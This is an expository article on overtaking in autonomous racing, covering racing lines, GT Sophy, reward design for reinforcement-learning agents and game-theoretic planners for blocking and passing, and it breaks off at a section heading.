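# Overtaking in autonomous racing as a test of strategic reasoning, aggression and competitiveness in AI agents

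## Autonomous racing and the terms needed to follow it

In autonomous racing, software drives the vehicles, with no human driver on board or steering remotely. Universities, companies and state-backed leagues stage races with full-size single-seaters, one-tenth-scale model cars and drones, and in video games. Much of the early work concerned speed on an empty track. When a second vehicle is present, the fastest way round also depends on what that vehicle does, and it may be trying to block. An *overtaking contest* is a race or staged scenario in which one agent (a program that takes in observations and acts on them) tries to pass another that may defend its place. Such contests interest AI researchers because the agent has to choose at speed when to attack and when to give way, and because spectators readily call its behaviour clever or aggressive.

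### One pass, step by step

A car alone on the track would follow the *racing line*, the path that takes it round the circuit in the least time. At a corner, the line starts at the outside edge, touches the inside edge halfway round and runs wide again at the exit. This makes the bend gentler and lets the car carry more speed. *(hu)Man vs. Machine*, a review of autonomous motorsport (Amaritei, Blackadder and colleagues, 2026), puts the time saved by following the line rather than driving down the middle at about 9.8% of the lap time on a narrow student-competition course. Most overtaking tactics arise because two cars cannot occupy the same point on the line at once.

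On the straight, the leading car pushes the air aside, so the car behind meets less resistance in its wake. This effect, called the *slipstream* (or draft), lets the follower gain on the leader without having more power. Before the corner, the follower must pull out and pick a side. The inside, here the right, is the shorter way to the corner, but it makes for a tighter turn and a slower exit. The outside keeps the better line but depends on the leader leaving room. The follower gains a metre for each metre it delays braking, until it brakes too late to make the turn and slides wide or into its rival.

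The leader has choices too. It can move to the inside early and cover the gap, which spoils its own entry to the corner. Choosing a line to stop a rival from passing, even if it means going slower, is called *blocking*. The leader can also hold the racing line and brake equally late. Or it can yield, which may be less of a disadvantage than it seems, because a car that has dived to the inside tends to leave the corner slowly, and the car it has just passed is now in its slipstream with another straight ahead. Regaining the place in this way is called *passing back*, and the threat of it makes the timing of a pass matter as much as the pass itself. GT Sophy, a racing agent that Sony trained in the video game Gran Turismo, had trouble with this timing. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) reported in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* that it took the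 first chance to pass on a straight and sometimes left its opponent enough road to use the slipstream and pass back.

### The parts of a racing agent

In a real car, the software works in four successive steps. *Perception* uses sensor readings to estimate where the car and its rivals are. *Prediction* estimates how the rivals will move over the next few seconds. *Planning* picks a path and a speed, and *control* converts them into steering, throttle and brake commands. Amaritei and colleagues report that the cars of the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) carry three lidars (laser scanners that measure distance), four radars and seven cameras for perception.

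Every step in the chain takes time. The same review reports a delay of 277 milliseconds from sensor to actuator for one university team's software in a slow student series. At 200 km/h, a car would travel about 15 metres in that time, which is several car lengths and could easily decide whether there is room to pass. A spectator therefore can't tell whether a car that hangs back behind a rival has a cautious planner or a good one working from outdated information.

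An agent in a simulator can skip much of this. The game gave GT Sophy the positions, velocities and accelerations of nearby cars and a map of roughly the next six seconds of road, coded as 60 points along each edge and along the centre line. GT Sophy only had to decide what to do, and it chose an action ten times a second.

Engineers build the deciding part in two main ways. One is *model predictive control*, which is optimisation over a short horizon. The planner starts from the car's present state x₀ and searches for the series of control inputs u₀, u₁, … that solves

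minimise Σₖ c(xₖ, uₖ) for k = 0, …, N − 1, subject to xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ).

Here f models how the car responds to its controls, c penalises lost time and harsh steering, and N is the number of steps the planner looks ahead. Further constraints keep the car on the track and away from where the rival will probably be. The car applies only the first input, u₀, then takes a new measurement and solves the problem again. The simplest version treats the rival as a moving obstacle on a path fixed in advance, so the planner can steer round it but cannot account for its reaction.

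Teams usually compute a racing line before the race and use a local planner to depart from it in traffic. *ForzaETH Race Stack* (Baumann, Ghignone and colleagues, 2024) describes several such planners, including one that searches a graph of possible paths and chooses whether to pass left, pass right, follow or go straight on. An engineer can, at least in principle, trace why such a planner made its choice. But these planners depend on an accurate model. Wurman and colleagues point out that at the limit of grip a small modelling error can be catastrophic, and other cars add much more to model.

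The alternative is *reinforcement learning*, in which the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, without being told how to take a corner or when to pull out of a slipstream. Training produces a *policy*, a rule (usually a neural network) that turns what the agent observes into its next action. The *reward function* is the formula that scores each step. If rₜ is the reward at step t, training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

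What the agent learns therefore depends heavily on the reward formula. GT Sophy's main reward was the distance in metres it had advanced along the centre line since the last observation, with deductions for leaving the track, touching a wall, sliding and colliding. This progress reward taught it to drive fast but did not reliably teach it to race. Behind a fast enough opponent, the agent learned to follow and keep earning reward without risking a crash. Wurman and colleagues then added a reward for ground gained on each nearby car, with an equal penalty for ground lost, and the agent learned to overtake. A spectator might have called the first version timid and the second bold, but the difference between them was this added term in the reward.

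The agent also needs opponents. In *self-play*, it trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, which has worked very well in board games. Self-play alone was not enough for racing. A person entering a difficult corner may brake a fraction of a second earlier than the agent would, and an agent that has only ever followed its own copies is unprepared for that and runs into the back of the car ahead. Sony's team therefore added agents from earlier experiments and the game's own slower computer drivers as opponents. Self-play widened to a varied pool of opponents is called *league play*.

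Racing against varied opponents still did not expose the agent to every situation it needed to learn. A pass out of the slipstream requires a rival just ahead on a long straight, which may happen a few times in a race or not at all. If that rival always keeps to the right, the agent learns to pass only on the left, a habit a human opponent would soon notice. With help from a retired Gran Turismo competitor, the team identified the situations likely to decide a race on each track. The agent then practised random variations of them, with simple controllers keeping the opponents on chosen paths, so its skill in passing comes partly from exercises that people designed.

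### Where the contests take place

Gran Turismo is a driving simulation for the PlayStation console. It models the physics in detail and lets up to 20 cars fight for position more or less as human racers do. The opponents are sometimes human. At important events, human judges called *stewards* review incidents and give penalties. A crash loses only time, so an agent can crash many thousands of times while it learns.

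F1TENTH, now called RoboRacer, uses real cars at one-tenth scale, which must sense and compute on board without satellite positioning. Time trials set the seeding for a knockout tournament of one-on-one races, each the best of three heats over ten laps. Baumann and colleagues put the price of a car at about 5,000 dollars, against 350,000 for one in the full-size Indy Autonomous Challenge. They link the lower price to F1TENTH's ability to leave head-to-head races unrestricted, since organisers with expensive cars limit how the cars may interact. F1TENTH cars reach about 15 metres a second, a fifth of the speed of the full-size cars.

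The Indy Autonomous Challenge gives university teams identical full-size cars, so they compete on software. Fox News' *Driverless racing goes global. Will fans care?* (2026) explains that in the challenge's passing competition, two cars take turns attacking and defending, and the software must manage the gap and judge when a move is safe. The danger is real, but the format decides in advance which car attacks, so it tests an agent's ability to pass better than it tests whether the agent would have chosen to attack at all.

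A2RL comes closest to ordinary motor racing. Its teams get identical cars derived from the Japanese Super Formula series and write the software that drives them. During the race, the teams watch from the garage and cannot send the cars any instructions. Several cars race one another for position at once. Much of the preparation still takes place in simulation. According to Motorsport.com's report, *A2RL’s first international race brings autonomous thrills to legendary circuit*, the teams learned the Italian circuit of Imola on a digital copy before their first visit in 2026 and had only ten days of testing on the real track.

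In drone racing, small four-rotor aircraft must fly through a series of gates in order, rather than follow a road. Researchers run these races in simulators and with real aircraft. A drone can pass above or below its rival as well as beside it, but all the drones must go through the same narrow gates, where they compete for space much as cars do at the entry to a corner. Research flights usually have no stewards, so the experimenters set the penalty for a collision.

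### How far full-size racing has come

Real autonomous race cars have improved quickly from a low start. In 2021 the Indy Autonomous Challenge replaced its planned head-to-head race with time trials and simple obstacle avoidance. At A2RL's first event, held in Abu Dhabi in 2024, some cars stopped on the track when they came close to another vehicle, and others queued behind them, unable to pass. The best car lapped ten seconds slower than the former Formula 1 driver Daniil Kvyat. Amaritei and colleagues report that a year later the gap was about 1.5 seconds and teams were making risky overtakes during the race.

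The Indy series had meanwhile moved from single-car to multi-car runs on ovals. In January 2025 it ran four cars over 20 laps at Las Vegas, and the winner, from the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia (Unimore), finished less than three-tenths of a second ahead of the University of Virginia's car. Assembly, a manufacturing magazine, called this the first successful completion of a multi-car autonomous race, which is accurate only if A2RL's halting first attempt does not count as a success. On 3 September 2026 the series held its passing competition on a road course for the first time, at Laguna Seca in California, and Unimore won. Purdue University's team came second and set the fastest autonomous lap of the circuit, 1:27.731, according to Purdue Engineering's *Purdue AI Racing team sets track record at Laguna Seca*.

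Two days later five A2RL cars started a 12-lap race at Imola, the league's first outside Abu Dhabi. Kinetiz, a team from Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, won from fourth on the grid, 10.963 seconds ahead of Constructor, the only other car to finish. The result is good evidence that Kinetiz had built a reliable car, but weak evidence about overtaking. According to Motorsport.com, the cars of Unimore and the Milanese team PoliMOVE ran first and second, less than a second apart, and the follower had not got past when a sensor failure stopped the leader and the two collided. The 2025 champions had already retired with a brake fault. Speaking to Al Zaabi in *UAE team Kinetiz triumphs as driverless racing series A2RL makes Imola debut*, Michael Sonderby, whose company SteerAI helped develop the league's original software, still named the speed of decision-making as the big challenge. The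 season's final round is due at Yas Marina in Abu Dhabi later in 2026, according to PlanetF1's *AI is getting frighteningly close to matching F1 drivers around a circuit*.

### Gran Turismo Sophy

Simulated racing reached its landmark earlier, in 2021. Sony AI, Sony's research arm, built an agent called GT Sophy with Polyphony Digital, the studio that makes Gran Turismo, and entered four copies of it as a team against four of the world's best players of the game. Each match had three races, with points for every finishing position and double points in the last race. The humans won the July match 86 to 70, although GT Sophy won two of the races. Sony's team then enlarged the agent's network and improved its training and pool of opponents, and GT Sophy won the October rematch 104 to 52.

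Since then Sony has turned the agent into a product. According to Sony AI's own *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026), it appeared in Gran Turismo 7 for a limited time in February 2023, became a permanent feature that November with more than 340 cars on nine tracks, and reached version 3.0 in a paid add-on in December 2025. The game's makers have adjusted its behaviour to make it enjoyable to race, which is a different aim from beating champions. Research has also continued, all of it in simulation. One later agent drives from camera views and motion sensors, without the game's exact data on its rivals, and in Sony's tests it consistently won from the back of a 20-car grid. Another project adds model predictive control on top of the trained policy, so that a user can make the agent drive more conservatively with about 100 laps of new data instead of the 80,000 an older method needed.

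People who follow these races soon start to talk about the cars as if they had personalities. Motorsport.com reports that their "coded personalities" shine through, one more aggressive and another averse to risk, and PlanetF1 describes teams adjusting the balance of aggression, control and speed until they find the personality that suits them. This may be only a manner of speaking. The same forceful pass might come from a reward for gaining ground, from training against rivals that always gave way, from a late sensor reading, or from a calculation that this particular opponent would yield. An observer may therefore not be able to tell from the pass alone what the agent is like.

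## Overtaking as a game between two drivers

An agent may force a pass because it has calculated that the other car will give way. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, describes this calculation exactly, and several groups have built it into racing software. *Strategic reasoning* here means choosing an action based on what the rival is expected to do, knowing that the rival is doing the same.

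Much good driving involves no strategic reasoning. The simplest model predictive control steers round a rival as it would any moving obstacle. Better software may predict that the car ahead will brake at its usual point before a corner and follow the racing line, and aim for the gap this will leave. But the predicted path stays the same whatever the follower does. If the follower pulls out to the inside, a real defender may move across, and may even do so early because it expected the move. A strategic planner has to make its forecast of the rival depend on its own plan, and allow for the rival forecasting its moves too.

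Let the attacker's plan be u, the defender's plan be v, and J(u, v) be a measure of how well the attacker does. A planner with a fixed prediction v̂ looks for the u that maximises J(u, v̂), which is an ordinary optimisation problem. In the strategic problem, v is the solution to the defender's own optimisation, which depends on u, so the planner has to solve the two together.

### One corner and two choices

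The simplest case that shows the difficulty has one corner, one attempt and two options for each driver. The attacker goes inside or outside. The defender has time to cover only one side, and both commit at the same moment. The table gives the attacker's chance of getting past, using invented numbers.

| | Defender covers inside | Defender covers outside |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker goes inside | 0.2 | 0.9 |
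| Attacker goes outside | 0.6 | 0.1 |

An attacker that expects the defender to cover the inside should go outside, where its chance of passing is 0.6 instead of 0.2. A defender that foresees this should cover the outside, which cuts the chance to 0.1. An attacker that foresees that response should go inside, where its chance is 0.9, and the defender should then cover the inside again. Each step is a *best response*, the action that does best against a given action of the rival, and the steps repeat in a cycle. So no pair of fixed choices is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one for each driver, from which neither gains by changing its own alone.

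There is an equilibrium if the drivers may choose at random. Let the attacker go inside with probability p. If the defender covers the inside, the pass succeeds with probability

0.2p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.6 − 0.4p,

and if the defender covers the outside, with probability

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

A defender that knows p will pick whichever is smaller. The first expression falls as p rises and the second grows, so the smaller of the two is largest where they meet. Setting 0.6 − 0.4p = 0.1 + 0.8p gives p = 5/12. Similarly, if the defender covers the inside with probability q, going inside succeeds with probability 0.9 − 0.7q and going outside with probability 0.1 + 0.5q. These are equal at q = 2/3. At the equilibrium, the attacker goes inside 5/12 of the time, the defender covers the inside two-thirds of the time, and the pass succeeds with probability 13/30, or about 43%.

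The attacker's best single chance is on the inside, but it goes there less than half the time because the defender guards that side more heavily. If the attacker were known always to go inside, the defender would already be there and the attacker would succeed 20% of the time. The attacker's strategy is how often it chooses each side, so an observer would need to watch many attempts to identify it.

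The equilibrium mix is also cautious. It gets the attacker past 43% of the time against any defender, even a poor one. Against a defender that covers the inside nine times in ten, always going outside would succeed 55% of the time, but the defender might notice and start covering the outside. Whether to take that risk depends on who the defender is and how quickly it learns.

If the defender has to commit first and the attacker can see its choice, the chance of a pass rises from 43% to 60%, because the defender will cover the inside and the attacker will go outside.

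### From two sides to thousands of paths

A real driver has a continuum of lines and braking points, and racing software must choose among them many times a second. Spica, Falanga and colleagues (2018), in *A Real-Time Game Theoretic Planner for Autonomous Two-Player Drone Racing*, wrote the problem down for two drones flying at a constant height. Let pᵢ(t) be the position of drone i at time t, and sᵢ(t) its distance along the course. Looking ahead a time T, drone i should

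maximise sᵢ(T) − sⱼ(T), subject to ‖pᵢ(t) − pⱼ(t)‖ ≥ d for every t up to T,

where j is the rival and d is the smallest separation allowed. Other constraints limit the speed and keep the drone on the course. In this objective, whatever one drone gains the other loses, which makes the game *zero-sum*. A race in which the two can actually crash is a *general-sum game*, since both can lose at once, and how much each would lose has a lot to do with which of them yields.

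Their planner searches for a Nash equilibrium by *iterated best response*. It guesses the rival's path and computes its own drone's best path against it. Then it holds its own drone's path fixed, computes the rival's best reply, and keeps alternating between the two. If the paths stop changing, neither drone can do better by slightly changing its own path, so the paths form a local Nash equilibrium. The planner ran 20 times a second on ordinary hardware, and the group tested it in simulation and on two real drones.

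Under plain iterated best response, a drone has no reason to block. It plans with its rival's path held fixed, so it treats the rival's progress, sⱼ(T), as a constant that it cannot reduce. Spica and colleagues therefore added an estimate of how much a shift in one drone's path would, through the separation constraint, reduce the other drone's progress. With this estimate, blocking emerged without a separate reward for it.

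### Leaders, followers and blocking

In a *Stackelberg game*, the two sides choose in turn rather than at the same moment. The leader commits to a plan u, and the follower sees it and plays its best response R(u). The leader picks the u that maximises its own result J(u, R(u)). Spica and colleagues rejected this model for drone racing, arguing that neither racer sees the other's plan first. But when the car in front has already moved across, the car behind can see what it has committed to, and this matters a great deal for blocking.

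Liniger and Lygeros (2017), in *A Non-Cooperative Game Approach to Autonomous Racing*, compared three games between two simulated miniature cars, 12 centimetres long, on an 18-metre track. Each car chooses from a finite set of paths covering about the next half second. In all three games, a path scores its progress in metres, and a path that leaves the track receives a large penalty. In the *sequential* game, only the follower is penalised for a collision, so the leader drives as if alone. In the *cooperative* game, both cars are penalised. The *blocking* game adds a bonus w for being ahead at the end of the path.

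One of their examples shows how the block works, with w = 0.5. If the leader drives straight on, it advances 0.88 metres, but the follower advances 0.90 and passes. If the leader takes a slightly curved path, it advances only 0.85, but every path that would take the follower past now ends in a collision, so the follower takes a slower path and advances 0.81. The leader's score is then 0.85 + 0.5 = 1.35 instead of 0.88, so a Stackelberg leader blocks. This pair of paths is not a Nash equilibrium, because if the follower takes the slower path, the leader can raise its score to 1.38 by driving straight. A follower that expected this would have tried to pass. Liniger and Lygeros conclude that blocking makes sense only if the leader is sure it can impose its path. Committing first helps the leader here because the block closes every faster way through, whereas in the covering game it hurt the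 defender by leaving one side open.

One difficulty with the Nash equilibrium is that a game may have more than one. In a simpler example from the cooperative game, there is an equilibrium in which the first car takes the direct path while the second goes round, and another in which they swap. If each car assumes the equilibrium it prefers, they collide. Liniger and Lygeros resolved this with a rule, set in advance, that the leader gets its preferred equilibrium.

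Each game was run from the same 500 random starting positions using the Stackelberg solution, and each run lasted about four laps. The cars were identical, but one planner braked late for corners while the other braked early and came out of them faster.

| Game | Passes | Runs in which the car that started ahead finished ahead | Wins, late braker to early braker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 113 | 384 | 156 to 344 |
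| Cooperative | 857 | 292 | 412 to 88 |
| Blocking | 414 | 329 | 307 to 193 |

Adding the bonus for staying ahead cut the number of passes by half. The leader in the sequential game, which ignores its rival, allowed even fewer and left the follower to avoid a crash. So the least strategic leader in the study was the hardest to pass, though collisions were slightly more frequent. In the last column, the early braker won more than two-thirds of the races under one set of payoffs and fewer than a fifth under another, although neither the cars nor their ways of taking corners changed. Ranking the two planners as racers would therefore mostly have measured how well each suited the chosen game.

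The planner was too slow for a real car. It was supposed to update every 20 milliseconds, but checking the two cars' paths against each other took a third of a second on average in the cooperative game and nearly two minutes at worst.

### Guessing the rival's level

*Level-k reasoning* stops the endless loop of the covering game after a few steps. A level-0 driver ignores the rival's reasoning, and a driver at each higher level plays the best response to the level below. In the covering game, a level-0 attacker might go for the inside. A level-1 defender then covers the inside, a level-2 attacker goes outside, and a level-3 defender covers the outside. A planner with a good estimate of its rival's level can play one level higher without computing an equilibrium.

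In *Competition-Aware Decision-Making Approach for Mobile Robots in Racing Scenarios*, Ji, Bae and colleagues (2024) built a defender of this kind for small simulated robots. Each robot has nine candidate paths, one for each combination of three accelerations and three positions across the track. The attacker's reward is the sum of its progress, half its lead over the defender and the sideways gap between the two. The defender's reward is the negative of that sum. Every second, the defender compares the attacker's last five positions with the paths that level-0, level-1 and level-2 attackers would have taken. It then raises its belief in the level that fits best and picks a path to beat an attacker of that level.

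An attacker can change its approach partway through a pass, and the pass may be over before the defender updates its estimate. Ji and colleagues therefore blended the defender's chosen path with a fail-safe path, which is the best reply to the level the defender currently believes least likely. The fail-safe path's weight grows to at most 20% while the attacker appears to keep to one level, and drops to zero when the attacker switches.

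They ran 200 trials against each type of attacker. Both the blended defender and an ordinary level-k defender blocked every attacker that kept to one level. Against attackers that picked paths at random, the blended defender blocked 96.5% of attempts and the ordinary one 94%. The difference was largest against ten human drivers, who used a steering wheel and pedals and made 20 attempts each. The blended defender blocked 91% of their attempts and the ordinary one 79.5%. Since both defenders estimated the rival's level, the gain against people came from trusting that estimate a little less.

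Those blocking rates overstate how well the defender blocked. An attempt counted as blocked unless the attacker got ahead within 60 seconds without a collision, so a crash counted as a block. The defender's reward also contained no penalty for crashing, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their method causes collisions when the attacker is irrationally aggressive. The attacker was also barely faster than the defender. Its top speed was 0.61 metres a second and the defender's was 0.60, so at top speed it could gain only 60 centimetres in the whole minute, and it started up to two metres behind. If it started two metres behind, it could not have passed a defender that held top speed.

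### Thinking while the race goes on

A racing planner computes while its vehicle moves, so a better plan that arrives late may be less useful than a rough one that arrives on time. Papuc (2025) tested this with simulated drones in *Interaction-aware autonomous drone racing*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. One planner solved for a Nash equilibrium, while the other used ordinary model predictive control and assumed that its rival would continue at constant velocity. The two planners raced each other 80 times at each of three speeds. The drone that led for longer won, but a drone lost immediately if it left the course, broke its speed limit or, as the attacker, came too close to the defender.

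In one version of the contest, the simulation paused until both planners had finished computing, while in the other it kept running as they computed. The table shows how many of the 80 races the game planner won.

| Speed limits, attacker and defender | Clock stopped for computing | Clock running |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 m/s | 80 | 41 |
| 3 and 2 m/s | 79 | 34 |
| 5 and 4 m/s | 40 | 15 |

When the clock was stopped for planning, the game planner, which models its rival's choices, had a nearly decisive advantage at the two lower speeds. At the highest speed, neither drone found room to pass, and whichever started in front won. Papuc first had to raise the simpler planner's collision penalty at this speed because that planner kept crashing. When the clock ran during planning, the game planner lost its advantage at low speed and did worse than the simpler planner at higher speeds. It typically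 took 47 milliseconds to plan, compared with 17 for the simpler planner, and occasionally took as long as two seconds. During these delays, the drone followed an old plan and sometimes flew off the course. All 34 of the game planner's medium-speed wins in these races came because the simpler planner got too close and broke the collision rule.

One remedy is to do most of the computation before the race. *Strategizing at Speed* (Papuc, Peters and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to approximate solutions of the same game, and reports that it beat both older planners in head-to-head races, in simulation and with real drones. *α-RACER* (Kalaria, Maheshwari and Sastry, 2024) uses simulated races between three cars to learn a single function that rises or falls by nearly the same amount as any one car's long-run reward when that car alone changes its settings. Maximising this function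 during the race gives an approximate Nash equilibrium without iterated best response. Each car has five settings, some of which bend its path round the car ahead or across the car behind. Overtaking and blocking are therefore built in, and the computation decides how much of each to use.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SGTP*, replaced exact optimisation with sampling. Their planner, for simulated one-tenth-scale cars, draws 128 random variations on its current steering and acceleration plan and uses a model of the car to work out where each would lead over the next 1.2 seconds. It discards any path that runs too near the edge of the track or that fails

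‖pᵢ(t) − p̂ⱼ(t)‖ ≥ 0.9 metres at every step, for every rival j,

where p̂ⱼ is the rival's predicted position. From the rest it takes the path with the lowest cost. The planner does this for every car in turn, twice over, holding the others' latest paths fixed, and then once more for its own car.

The planner's objective function has one part for following the racing line smoothly and another for competing with a rival. The competitive part rewards staying within eight metres of the rival and ending ahead of it, and penalises coming within a metre. A car already ahead also gets a reward proportional to 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is its sideways distance from the line the rival is expected to take, so the reward is greatest when the car is directly in the rival's way. Li and colleagues had therefore built in a reward for the blocking they observed, although the planner still had to find when blocking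 was worth leaving the racing line.

In 42 races against two rivals on seven tracks, SGTP won 95.24%, all without a collision, and took an average of 0.095 seconds per plan. When Li and colleagues removed the competitive term from its objective, the win rate fell to 50%. These are good results for a real-time planner, but the races favored it. The rivals ran the same planner with their reference speeds cut by a tenth, and SGTP could win by covering more distance than they did, without overtaking them. By the end of a race, SGTP had overtaken 75% of the cars that started ahead of it. The competing methods raced slowed copies of themselves or, in two cases, a third planner, so their win rates don't show which method would beat which.

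Li and colleagues also added errors to the planner's predictions of its rivals. With the larger errors, nearly all the wins were still free of collisions, but the average spell of close racing fell from about a second to 0.36 seconds, which would have made the car look more timid to a spectator.

### Does a win show reasoning?

The designers of a planner that computes an equilibrium do much of the thinking beforehand, so a win doesn't establish that the planner reasoned better than its rival. They decide what counts as success, which paths each car can consider and how the rival will choose among them. In the miniature-car study, the cars even shared their candidate paths. Liniger and Lygeros assumed that each car would drive the path the solution assigned to it, though they noted that a blocking leader could gain by deceiving the other car. SGTP predicts its rivals by applying its own cost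 function to them, and in the main test the rivals did use that function. A win under these conditions shows that the model of the rival was good enough and that the computation finished in time.

Race results do not always reflect how well a planner models its rival. At medium speed, the Delft game planner fell from 79 wins to 34 when it had to plan in real time, although it modeled the rival in exactly the same way. In the miniature-car races, the leader that was hardest to pass did not consider its rival at all.

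One can reply in defense of these planners that a chess program also gets its rules from a programmer, and that no designer knows what the rival will do at the next corner, so the agent still has to infer that during the race. The defending car in Ji and colleagues' work, for example, was not given the attacker's level but inferred it from a few steps of movement. It chose its path based on how an attacker of that level would expect it to behave.

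This reply seems right, because strategic reasoning is defined by how an agent's choice depends on its rival's, regardless of who specified the game. An engineer can also inspect one of these planners for this dependence, which is much harder with an agent that learned its tactics from reward. But the agent infers only which of three levels fits its rival, along with a path for each level from a list of nine. Against the attackers that moved at random, the estimate kept jumping between levels because none of them fitted, yet the defender still blocked 96.5% of the time. It did not need to read its rival correctly to score well, so its high score against people is weak evidence that it read them correctly.

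A harder test would use a rival that does not match the designer's model. Li and colleagues came close by putting a different planner, based on model predictive control, behind two SGTP defenders. The races lasted 12 seconds on average, because a collision ended the run, and fewer than 4% of the attacker's wins were free of contact. They count this as effective defence, but it could equally mean that the defenders moved in front of a car whose response they had misjudged. The published figures do not distinguish between these explanations.

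## Do learned racing agents reason about their rivals?

A game-theoretic planner makes an explicit forecast of its rival's actions, which an engineer can compare with what the rival then does. A policy trained by reinforcement learning makes no explicit forecast, and anything it has learned about rivals is stored in its network's weights. Werner, Seyde and colleagues write in *Dynamic Multi-Team Racing* that learned planners reason about interactions "only implicitly". Implicit reasoning is hard to tell from no reasoning, so researchers have to look at how the agent's behaviour changes when the rival changes.

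### Three explanations of one pass

Suppose a learned agent passes a rival on the right. It may simply be faster, and the rival happened not to be on the line it would have driven on an empty track. It may have reacted to the rival being on the left. Or it may have anticipated that the rival would move left.

Experimenters can test the first explanation by removing the rival. If the agent still drives the same path at the same speed, it was not responding to the rival when it passed. Experimenters can also compare two agents with the same top speed, only one of which trained against rivals.

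Reaction and anticipation are harder to separate. Changing the rival's current position and velocity and watching the agent's action shows whether the policy depends on the rival at all. A stricter test keeps the position and velocity the same and changes the driver. For example, two rivals might reach the same point at the same velocity, but one has defended the inside at every corner so far and the other has left it open. An agent that has formed a view of its rival should treat them differently. A policy without memory, whose only inputs are its own state and the rival's current position and velocity, can't do this because it receives the same inputs both times.

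Such a policy can still have a kind of foresight. Training teaches it to prefer actions with a high value of

Q(x, y, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | x, y, a],

the discounted reward that follows on average when it takes action a in that situation. The average runs over whatever the training rivals did next. If they usually moved left when the agent moved left, Q already includes their move, and the best action may be one that pays only because of it. The agent then anticipates the usual rival of its training, with no estimate of the particular one in front of it. The sign to look for is an action that would be a waste of time if the rival did not respond.

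### Passing a car without recognising one

In *Accelerating Real-World Overtaking in F1TENTH Racing Employing Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2025), Steiner, van der Spuy and colleagues trained an agent in simulation and then put it in a real one-tenth-scale car. The agent received its speed, its steering angle and ten averaged lidar distances covering 270 degrees. None of these twelve numbers indicates whether a nearby object is a car or a wall. Without earlier readings, the agent also cannot work out how fast the object in front is moving.

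The agent was rewarded for progress along the track and penalised for coming within half a metre of any obstacle or changing its steering sharply, with a penalty of 25 for a crash. An early version was also rewarded for overtaking, but it drove poorly whenever no car was directly ahead, so the group removed that reward. GT Sophy had needed one. Progress was probably enough here because the four training rivals could reach only 1.5 metres a second and the agent could reach 2, so staying behind a rival always reduced its reward.

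The comparison agent used the same learning algorithm and had the same top speed, but trained on empty tracks. Each agent then made 300 attempts to pass a single slower car on an unfamiliar simulated track, 100 against each of three driving programs. The agent trained with rivals passed in 88% of its attempts and the comparison agent in 55%. On a real track the figures were 87% and 56%.

Speed alone was therefore enough for more than half of the passes, and training among other cars added about another 30 percentage points. Steiner and colleagues found that the agent trained alone kept to its usual line and got past when the rival happened to be on a different one. Where the two lines met, it slowed down or crashed, whereas the agent trained with rivals left its line and went around the other car.

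Reaction is enough to explain this, and an agent with these inputs could hardly do more. The real-world test was also easy. The slower car was limited to 0.75 metres a second, half the agent's top speed, and never tried to block. When it was running one of the two learned policies, it even helped avoid a collision as the agent passed. Steiner and colleagues left blocking rivals to future work.

### Two drones, one of them on the ground

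A more informative experiment used drones that receive their rival's position and velocity. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained two 32-gram drones against each other in simulation, then flew them in a hall where cameras tracked both. Each drone had its own network during training, and afterward the researchers kept only the network that had earned more reward.

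The experiment tested whether drones would learn racing skills from a reward that specified little about how to race. A drone earned 10 points for passing a gate while in the lead, 5 for passing one while behind, and 50 for completing a lap first. It lost 2 points for a terminal crash, 0.1 for each step in contact with something, and a small amount for turning violently. The formula had no term for speed, overtaking or blocking. The 5 points encouraged even a losing drone to follow the course, so the reward was not only for winning.

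Pasumarti and colleagues call this reward *sparse* because it is given only at certain events, whereas the usual *dense* reward in drone racing is given at every step for getting closer to the next gate. They trained drones with each kind of reward, both alone and with a rival, and raced every pair in 50 simulated three-lap races. The last column of the table shows how often the drone trained with the sparse reward and a rival beat each of the others on a figure-of-eight course.

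| Reward | Rival in training | Beaten by the sparse-reward drone trained with a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Dense: distance gained towards the next gate | No | 100% |
| Sparse: gates and laps | No | 62% |
| Dense, plus ground gained on the rival | Yes | 66% |
| Sparse: gates and laps, with more for being first | Yes | (not raced against itself) |

Its average win rate was 91.17% over two courses, each with and without obstacles. That average overstates its skill at racing against others, because in five of the twelve pairings the rival had never learned to complete the course, and beating such a rival takes little strategy. The obstacles forced a drone to fly away from the next gate before reaching it. The dense reward penalizes this, so the drones trained with it failed on both obstacle courses. The sparse-reward drone trained alone failed on one of them. The 84% win rate against the dense-reward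 drone trained alone, on the harder course without obstacles, is better evidence of skill because that rival could complete the course 98% of the time.

Each pairing raced only three times in the real world. On the figure-of-eight, the drone trained by competition did better against the dense solo drone, but their average win rates over all opponents were equal. The competitive drone had drawn all three races against the dense drone trained with a rival, which flew erratically outside simulation and lost to every other opponent. In two of those races, the competitive drone crashed while clearly ahead. A drone that ignored its rival would presumably have kept flying and won.

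These results do not separate speed from strategy. Pasumarti and colleagues came closer in another test, apparently run in simulation, that compared how the drone flew on the harder course when its rival was racing and when the rival had crashed.

| | Rival racing | Rival crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed | 9.9 m/s | 8.7 m/s |
| Mean speed | 5.9 m/s | 5.3 m/s |
| Speed at the final gate | 8.3 m/s | 5.4 m/s |

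The network, the drone and the course were the same, so only the rival can account for the difference. The reward explains its direction. Let c be the chance of crashing before the end of the lap, and w the chance of finishing first if the drone doesn't crash. Leaving aside the gates and the discount, the lap bonus is worth

50 × (1 − c) × w

on average. Flying faster raises c, but against a racing rival it raises w too, so some extra risk pays. When the rival is on the ground, w is 1 at any speed and the drone gains most by keeping c low. At the final gate, it flew about a third slower.

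The policy therefore responds sensibly to the rival's state, but this does not show that the drone represents its rival as an opponent that has given up. The network receives the rival's position and velocity and keeps no record of earlier moments, so it would respond the same way to a rival hovering at the same spot and about to set off again. The drone has learned to associate a motionless rival with safe reward, which requires no model of the rival's intentions. Pasumarti and colleagues also cite blocking as a sign of strategy, including a real race in which the leader took a wide line that led the other drone to hit a gate. One trajectory cannot show whether the leader took that line because of its effect on the other drone.

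### The feint
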